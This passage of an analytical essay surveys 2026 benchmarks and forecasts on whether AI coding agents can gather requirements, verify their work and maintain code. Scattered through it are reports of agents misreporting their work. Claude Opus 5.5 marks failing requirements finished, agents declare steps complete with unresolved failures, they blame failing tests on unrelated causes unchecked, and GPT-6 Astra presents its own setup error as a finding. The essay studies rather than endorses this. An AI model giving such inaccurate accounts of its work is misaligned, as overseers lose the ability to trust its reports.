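Language models played the people in all these conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra played the 26 colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and KIberblick notes that the study did not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another simulation of office life, warns that its coworkers may be more cooperative or patient than real people. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which gives coding agents users with different expectations, lists checking its simulated users against human review as future work.

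Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that simulated users can behave differently from real developers, and that the personality chosen for them can substantially change an agent's score. Their own simulated user copies the phrasing of developers in real sessions, but it can reveal only facts from a list the researchers prepared for each task. The sessions also came from one company's assistant, so developers elsewhere may talk to agents differently.

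Simulating colleagues could bias the results in either direction. A simulated colleague is always available and never tires of questions, which makes an agent's job easier. But a real colleague who saw the agent making a mistake might step in unprompted, or might mention a relevant fact in passing. A simulated colleague with strict limits on what it may say will do neither, so the agent has to ask for every fact it needs.

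A more basic limitation of these simulations, shared with *SWE-Clar* and *ICAE-Bench*, is that somebody has already settled the answers, even where the records contradict one another. The requirements also change only in limited ways. In FeatureLoop, users add requirements but never withdraw any. The changeable user in the SWE-DIVE example only came to prefer a different method, and the tests still checked for the original repair. A real manager might see the subscription pause working and decide that a cheaper plan would keep more customers. The agent would then have to remove most of its work without breaking the rest, and these results provide little evidence of how well it would do that.

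Some of the findings do not depend on how realistic the colleagues were. GPT-6 Astra completed no more assignments when it had all the requirements from the start, so awkward colleagues cannot explain why it failed the rest. They also cannot explain why Claude Opus 5.5 reported requirements as finished when the code failed its tests. The share of requirements that Claude obtained from colleagues, 64%, is much less certain, because more talkative or more evasive colleagues could have changed it a great deal.

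### Training agents to ask, and comparing them with people

Agents may ask poor questions mostly because developers have not trained them to ask good ones. On SWE-CoWork, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues an average of zero messages and learned just under 2% of what they knew, according to KIberblick. A model that can write complicated code is surely able to send a message, but if its training tasks came with all the information it needed, asking would never have earned it a reward.

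Simulated companies could change this, since they produce the automatic scores that reinforcement learning requires. By Wei's argument, agents should then quickly get better at asking questions. But they might also learn the habits of simulated colleagues, such as how many times to repeat a question before a language model reveals the answer. The test with full requirements also showed that better questions would not be enough by themselves.

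Human engineers also struggle with scattered requirements, so low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. None of these software benchmarks seems to report a human baseline. PACE-Bench comes closest because it scored developers' changes, but those developers had worked with agents.

A human baseline for SWE-CoWork would need a longer time limit. Few people could write 3,000 lines of working code in an unfamiliar repository in eight hours, even without having to question six colleagues first. Researchers could give experienced developers a few weeks with the same simulated colleagues, and give agents the same assignments with real colleagues. If the developers also obtained only about two-thirds of the requirements, the simulation would probably be the cause. If they obtained nearly all of them, and agents did no better with real colleagues, the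 shortfall would be due to the agents.

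## Whether agents' repeated work corrects errors or accumulates them

The iteration view depends on two premises about long projects. Agents must be able to write checks that catch their own mistakes, and a codebase must stay workable as they extend it, so that the tenth feature is not much harder to add than the second. Neither premise matters much when an agent does a single task with tests someone else wrote, so several benchmarks from 2026 make agents write their own tests or keep building on their own code.

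### How to test a test suite

A passing test suite is reassuring only if the tests would have failed on a faulty program. Mutation testing measures this by making many copies of a working program, putting one fault in each, and running the suite on every copy. The suite catches a faulty copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails on it.

Suppose customers can pause a subscription for up to 90 days, so the program rejects a pause if `days > 90`. A mutant might reject it if `days >= 90`. The two programs differ only for a pause of exactly 90 days, so a developer who tests pauses of 30 and 200 days won't detect the mutant.

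*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) applied this method to 165 command-line applications from *ProgramBench*. The agent gets a detailed specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, and has to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The evaluators discard any test that wrongly fails on the original program, then run the rest on an average of 74 mutants, each of which breaks one requirement. Separately, the same models write the program from the same specification, and the evaluators score it with a reference suite.

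| Model | Mutants its tests caught | Reference tests its program passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average, but every model's tests caught fewer than 60% of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build "software they cannot verify". The two percentages are not quite comparable, however, because the researchers refined the mutants until 73% of them failed exactly one reference test, out of a median of 679 per application. To catch such a mutant, an agent has to think of nearly the same test. Many real bugs break several things at once and are easier to find.

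The agents' test suites did badly because they had too few cases, not because the agents misunderstood the specification. For the top four models, between 88% and 96% of the tests were correct, and letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. For example, one mutant of a code search program that accepts several files ignores the second file. Opus caught it with a two-file test, but Sol missed it because it tested only one file at a time.

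Other tests covered the right feature but accepted almost any result. One program can write a helper script for the Elvish command-line shell, and a mutant wrote one for a different shell instead. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

### What a 60% catch rate would imply

By the error-recovery formula, an agent that errs in 1% of steps and catches 60% of its errors has a 13% chance of completing a 500-step task. It would need to catch about 86% of its errors to have a 50% chance.

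This is only an illustration, because the mutants are not a sample of the mistakes that agents make. The catch rate could be higher, since agents also find errors by running the program and reading its code. It could be lower, because the mutants do not include misread requirements, which an agent repeats in both its program and its tests.

The benchmark's specifications were also unusually good. On 30 applications that their own developers had documented extensively, Sol caught 4.0% of mutants when it worked from that documentation and 25.5% when it worked from the benchmark's specification.

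TestSuiteBench does not show how well people would do, either. Its reference suites catch every mutant only because the researchers chose mutants that those suites catch. Another mutation study, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026), compared tests in real projects and reached the conclusion in its title. But its researchers could not establish how much people had guided or rewritten Claude's tests, so the study may have measured people and Claude working together.

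*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found weaker tests in agents' attempts to make open-source programs faster. In most of the fixes that maintainers accepted, the agent's tests also passed on the slow original, so they could not show that the fix had worked. Nine of the 30 accepted fixes either did not speed up the program significantly or slowed it down.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

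Tests also miss qualities that matter to the next developer. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could merge into their official code without more work.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such tasks from scratch.

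In METR's larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the automatic tests.

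Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval, though the second estimate is less stable.

Each agent had only one attempt. The agents' code quality was also improving, and accounted for most of the difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

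In mid-2026, models still produced working code more often than code that also met a stricter standard of design and taste, though the gap varied greatly by model. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) scores each model on both measures. GPT-5.5 had the highest score for working code, 56.8%, but only 15.9% on the stricter measure. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. A developer who chose a model by test results alone would have picked GPT-5.5, even though its code was much less likely than Claude Fable 5's to meet the stricter standard.

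Some of the reluctance to accept agents' code may come from distrust. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. When the change reorganised existing code, 146 reviewers were less willing if an AI had written it, and 21 were more willing. Distrust cannot explain METR's result, because METR's maintainers did not know who had written the code.

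There is also evidence that agents' accepted code is no worse than people's. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' changes meant to speed up code, compared with 65% of people's, but it found no significant difference between agents' and people's changes in their effect on standard measures of maintainability.

### Building repeatedly on the same code

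*Multi-step SWE*, from November 2026, more closely resembles how programs change over time. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. In every chain, the agent has two to four hours for each step and continues from the code it left after the previous one. It solves the chain only if it passes every step.

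Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but solved the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the chains, all nine models failed, even with four attempts each. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

Errors clearly persist, but this comparison exaggerates how much they spread. Most steps retest what the agent built earlier, so a single unrepaired fault can make every later step fail, even if the new work is perfect. Difficult chains and weaker models also produce more failures at every step. Starting some agents from a correct solution to the previous steps, as the researchers plan to do, could separate these causes.

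*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring each stage's new behaviour separately. The benchmark, from October, follows 73 features as they grow over 2 to 10 stages, reconstructed from the histories of real projects. In one example, the agent adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it, and finally support for uploading files. The agent never learns whether an earlier stage passed.

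Averaged over ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of features fully worked at the end. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. The gap was nearly as large when agents attempting the same stage of the same feature were compared (72.6% against 29.0%), so harder features do not explain it. Stronger agents might explain some of it.

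More surprisingly, agents damaged the project's existing behaviour in only 3.3% of the runs that produced a working new feature. When they had passed every earlier stage, agents were about as likely to pass a late stage as an early one. This favours the second premise, although weaker agents and harder features drop out of the comparison as the stages progress, which could hide a decline.

Undetected errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures after the first stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent noticed nothing wrong. Agents noticed an error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so they were far better at fixing old errors than at finding them.

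The agents' own test results barely predicted whether their work was correct. When an agent finished a stage with its tests passing, the new behaviour was correct 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when it finished with a test failing. Agents attributed 321 of those 367 failing tests to something unrelated or to an existing fault. They could have checked this by running the same test on the code they started with, but did so in only 23 cases.

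OpenAI has warned that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them for one particular change. To check whether the hidden tests were fair, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong. In the other 26, the agent could have inferred it from the specifications or the existing code.

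Those 34 cases are hard to reconcile with the two-part view, which predicts that agents will correct the errors a specification covers and accumulate only the others. They are equally hard to reconcile with the iteration view, because the agents had tested their work and the tests had passed.

### Whether the code itself gets worse

A program can pass its tests while becoming harder to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 problems in which an agent extends its own program through 3 to 8 checkpoints. The specifications describe only what users see, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, then a more powerful kind of search, and finally three more languages. If it wrote the first version for Python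 alone, it may have to redo much of the work.

The first measure, structural erosion, is the extent to which complexity piles up in a few overgrown functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and its complexity here is roughly the number of separate paths through it. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

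For example, a function with complexity 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is three functions with complexity 5 and 16 lines each, their combined mass is 60, and erosion is 200/260, or 77%. If the agent split the large function into four simple ones, erosion would fall to zero. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 known wasteful patterns.

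Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing nearly identical code for each of seven options. They also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub.

| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
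| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Agents' programs also deteriorated several times faster per checkpoint than the human projects did per sampled change. This comparison is rough because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a young program, while many of the human projects were large and well established.

The generality view predicts that poor design decisions will accumulate, and these figures suggest that they do. It is less clear that those decisions are why the agents fail. No model solved any problem from start to finish, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues told it to avoid bloated and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed only 9.2% of checkpoints. Cleaner code evidently did not make the next few extensions easier. The benefit may take longer to appear, since the compiler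 in Naur's story took about ten years to become useless.

### What might stop errors from accumulating

Greenblatt's suggestion that separate agents write separate tests has limited support. When Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini, the share of mutants caught rose from 54% for Opus alone to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, the share would have risen to about 82%. Different models apparently miss many of the same cases, at least when they work from the same document.

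An independent source of correct answers seems to help more than another agent's opinion. In *Multi-step SWE*, the runs that succeeded where others failed differed mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, one successful run of Claude Opus 5.5 found and built an established set of conformance tests, then fixed the bugs they revealed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon checked only that its program could communicate with one existing implementation. Carlini's use of GCC worked for the same reason. Even a new product often has a reference like this for some parts, such as payment messages or file formats.

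Spending more also helps. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of mutants at its lowest reasoning setting, for 45 cents per application, and 46.5% at its highest, for $2.40. If each further fivefold increase in spending added the same 15 points, the model would catch 86% for somewhat under $200. That would be cheap for a thorough test suite, but nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and the last mutants are probably the hardest to catch.

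Better scaffolds could correct some obviously bad habits. In *Multi-step SWE*, only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it listed specific failures but stopped anyway, typically with an hour left. A scaffold could send the agent back to work, rerun the tests from every earlier stage, and check whether a failing test had also failed at the start. It could also make the agent test its suite on mutants, which Opus did unprompted for 33 of the 165 applications. But extra time may help little without better checks, because successful and failed sessions at the same step lasted about equally long.

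Developers may also be able to turn maintainers' standards into checks. For the benchmark FrontierCode, the AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers define what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that evaluators then grade each change with hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria, which include the project's conventions. Developers could use these grades as rewards in training. However, the grades take a lot of work to produce, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts at 40 hours per task.

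Another reply is that a team can schedule clean-up. The instructions in *SlopCodeBench* do not test this fairly, because they required agents to write tidy code while adding features, with no separate time to reorganise it. Those instructions lowered erosion and verbosity from the start, but in most cases both still rose at about the usual rate. A dedicated clean-up session might do better. It would also change a lot of working code at once, so it would be safe only if the tests could catch whatever it broke, which returns to the first premise.

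Finally, newer models may make fewer mistakes. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, as of 21 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score under the strict rule that all earlier requirements must still work. It passed 16.3% of checkpoints, only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5 had passed in the original study. Its verbosity was 0.16, slightly below the average for the human projects, but its erosion was 0.56, well above their average. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both passed fewer checkpoints than GPT-5.5.

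Progress has therefore been much slower here than on the web products of ViBench 2.0. This may be partly because the hidden tests in *SlopCodeBench* cover unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the specification. The newer models do better on the central tests, which check only behaviour that the specification states or shows. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all of these at 74% of checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 did at 67%.

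## Whether software skill and general ability arrive together, and what forecasters expect

If building software is AI-complete in the strongest sense, a system that can do all of it can also do any other job at a computer. Software benchmarks alone cannot test this claim, because it also covers what the same system can do in other jobs.

### The logical test

Let S be the ability to do all ordinary software work, from a customer's first request to years of maintenance, and J the ability to do any other job at a computer. The claim is then:

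software is AI-complete → any system with S also has J

To refute the claim, a system would have to have S and still keep failing at other jobs. Suppose an agent ran the language company's software alone for two years to everyone's satisfaction, but the company still could not trust it to plan an advertising campaign or edit a lesson video. That would show that building software does not need general intelligence. All current agents can do only part of the software work, so they do not have S, and their failures at other jobs neither support nor refute the claim.

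If S and J arrived in the same year, we would learn less than if they arrived in different years. Software might require general intelligence, or developers might just have trained the same models for both.

The test has two loopholes. First, a defender of the claim could say that an agent that cannot edit videos lacks S, because a customer might ask for a program that edits videos. This is the trivial reduction again, and it makes the claim true by definition, so people would have to agree in advance on which ordinary software counts. Second, a defender can always ask for one more year, so people would also have to agree on a deadline.

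### How uneven current models are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI makes separate indices for mathematics and software by keeping D and α fixed and recalculating C from each field's benchmarks alone. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

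Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had likewise done better at software than their overall scores would suggest. A company can apparently push software skill somewhat ahead of other abilities, perhaps through its choice of training.

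The gaps are small, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about 14 months apart, so a six-point gap represents roughly four months of progress. The indices also compare models only with one another, and Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so they cannot be used to tell whether AI has improved faster in software than in mathematics, or in which field it is closer to human level.

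In other rankings, the model that is best at coding is often, but not always, the best overall. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led the coding index and was also five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the general index. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law and chip design, while calling it bad at software engineering. It scored only 19.3% overall, though safety filters that block some tasks may have lowered its score.

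The unevenness is more striking across a single model's results on different kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The same model completed 8 of the 101 assignments in SWE-CoWork. In late 2026, internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI also produced proofs that settled long-standing open problems, including a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing described in Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026).

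An AI system can evidently be very good at mathematics without being able to do all of software engineering. This doesn't bear directly on the logical test, which is whether a system that could do all of software engineering could also do everything else.

The Remote Labor Index might be a suitable place to run that test. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially better than their predecessors. If agents reached an automation rate of nearly 100% on the web applications and stayed far lower on the rest for years, that would count against AI-completeness,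 though a freelance web project is much smaller than most of the software discussed here.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standard it sets for employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

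The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

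In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

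The result slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch had already removed chart-making from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates it. If evaluators drop each task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always make models look far from ready.

These failures resemble the ones in software. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about its own experiment is much like that of the coding agents in *FEATUREARC*, which blamed failing tests on something unrelated without checking. The main divide may therefore be between checkable and uncheckable work within each field, rather than between software and other fields.

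If that is right, judgement is most of what agents still lack in software. The generality view implies that they should gain it in all fields at once. Greenblatt's impression, however, is that judgement transfers poorly between fields. If so, developers could train models to have good judgement about software well before they have it about advertising or film.

### Two figures from Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, 2026). Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times their 2024 level. But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August.

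The figures differ so much mainly because writing code is different from leading work. If an engineer decides to build a tool, gives Claude the task and reviews the result, Claude may write all the code, but the engineer has led the work. AI research also includes choosing and interpreting experiments, which may take a lot of thought and very little code. Both figures are therefore consistent with the two-part view, on which agents should take over coding long before they decide what to code.

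That view is harder to reconcile with the speed of the change. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so its share rose at least 26-fold in six months. People still supervised this work and may have chosen its goals. But if Claude's share keeps rising, supporters of the two-part view will have less and less that they can say only people do.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in securities filings, so the figure for code is probably accurate, though it doesn't measure how good or necessary the code was. The 26% figure is less reliable because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

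An outside estimate suggests that AI has sped up progress far less than the 45-fold increase in code might imply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Brooks's formula gives the same factor if AI has removed half of all the effort. The match may be a coincidence, since METR estimated how quickly the models improved, not how staff spent their time. Still, if writing code was never most of the work, one would expect a large increase in code to come with only a modest increase in progress.

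### How far other work may lag behind software

Time horizons can help set the deadline that the logical test needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons in other fields have followed similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one field's horizon is r times shorter than another's, and both double every d months, then:

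lag in months = d × log₂ r

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that cites The Information, gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is about two years behind, and one whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter is about three years behind. A gap of two or three years between S and J would therefore be ordinary unevenness, and only a longer gap would count strongly against AI-completeness. The timelines implied by the generality view and the iteration view may be closer than their supporters think.

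This calculation is rough because time horizons across fields may not keep doubling at the same rate. A tenfold increase is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

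METR published its latest horizons on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

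Models did worse on the new tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves building software, which again suggests that the weakness is not specific to programming.

To measure time horizons, METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so a one-week horizon might represent only a day or two of that employee's work.

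The gap between METR's tasks and everyday work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. By the formula above, work inside these companies is about a year and a half behind METR's tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, so this lag may be increasing.

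Greenblatt had estimated only a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks at AI companies. Part of the disagreement may be due to method, since Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the companies may define success and task length differently from METR. But even a tenfold gap would mean that companies get reliable help with much shorter tasks than METR's headline figure suggests.

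### What each view implies for forecasts

If the generality view is right, a forecast of fully automated software development is nearly a forecast of general AI. Erdil and colleagues, however, expect software development to be automated later than much other office work.

On the iteration view, software skill should arrive before general AI and help to bring it about, because agents that can do all the engineering in AI research would speed up that research. On the two-part view, automated coding would speed up research less, because people would still have to choose what to build.

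How much faster research would go depends on how much of it is easy to verify. Greenblatt argues in the post for Redwood Research that not much of it is, because most experiments are expensive to run or require judgement. Agents can more easily take over efficiently implementing precisely specified experiments, building internal tools, and running cheap experiments with prompts and scaffolds. Greenblatt expects that very high performance on these tasks alone would speed up research moderately until something else held it back.

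However, Greenblatt thinks that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would greatly speed up that progress. With moderately better judgement, agents might become such engineers and do months of work on their own while people supplied the ideas. In spring 2026, matching the research taste of the best human experts still seemed at least several years away.

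This possibility complicates the logical test. If automating software led to general AI within a year, the two would arrive almost together even though software had not required general intelligence. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether models released during that year could already do all ordinary software work while failing at other jobs.

### How the forecasts have fared

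Most forecasts of AI progress over the past year and a half were too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored them in October 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (experienced forecasters) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on the math benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

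These errors are a good reason to doubt anyone who says that agents cannot improve quickly. They are weaker evidence about full software delivery, because a mathematics benchmark is a checkable target, and all three views are consistent with fast progress on those. Another forecast was about the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which can grow quickly even if agents never finish a project alone.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model measured at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

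Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). One reason for the large increase was that people can divide long projects into shorter jobs, as a commenter on Greenblatt's post also suggested. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers, dividing a project of any size and assigning the pieces to others.

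Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. On this argument, the division still takes a good deal of understanding.

The January forecast was too low, since a working week is about 40 hours, well above Cotra's median. The February forecast may prove slightly too high. If the horizon was 40 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December.

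The projected figure is too close to 100 hours to decide the matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling times were reliable to within 10%, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applies to the new tasks, the projected figure would be above 100 hours.

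In a spring 2026 post, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks were about 20 times those on METR's tasks. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind that did not need many new ideas would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be only hours or days.

No published measurement settles this yet. Twenty times a working week would fall short, while a hundred times, about two years of work, would just qualify. The copy of gotree in MirrorCode, which would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, fits the lower figure more easily, but the model that made it is no longer among the best.

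| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Much too low, as models reached 94% by September |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | Too low, as Todd counted $100 billion by July |
| Cotra, January: horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks | End of 2026 | Too low, as METR now finds about a working week |
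| Cotra, February: horizon of more than 100 hours | End of 2026 | Too close to call |
| Greenblatt: horizon of years to decades on easy-to-verify tasks | End of 2026 | Not measured |
| Cotra: 10% chance that AI does all AI research and development | End of 2026 | Very unlikely to happen in the weeks left |
| Greenblatt: just under 30% chance of the same | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

The last two forecasts matter most for the three views, because AI research includes both large software projects and judgement about what to try. Cotra thought that even predicting full automation of software engineering required "an aggressive read of the evidence", and that automating research would also take creativity and judgement, at which models were still worse than people. If Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, complete automation by the end of December would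 be extraordinary. Cotra gave it only a 10% chance, so it would hardly count against the forecast if it didn't happen.

Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 15%, then nearly doubled it after seeing agents complete very large software tasks that were easy to check. Someone who holds the generality view would have less reason to do so, because success at checkable tasks would be weak evidence of when agents will acquire the judgement the rest of the work requires.
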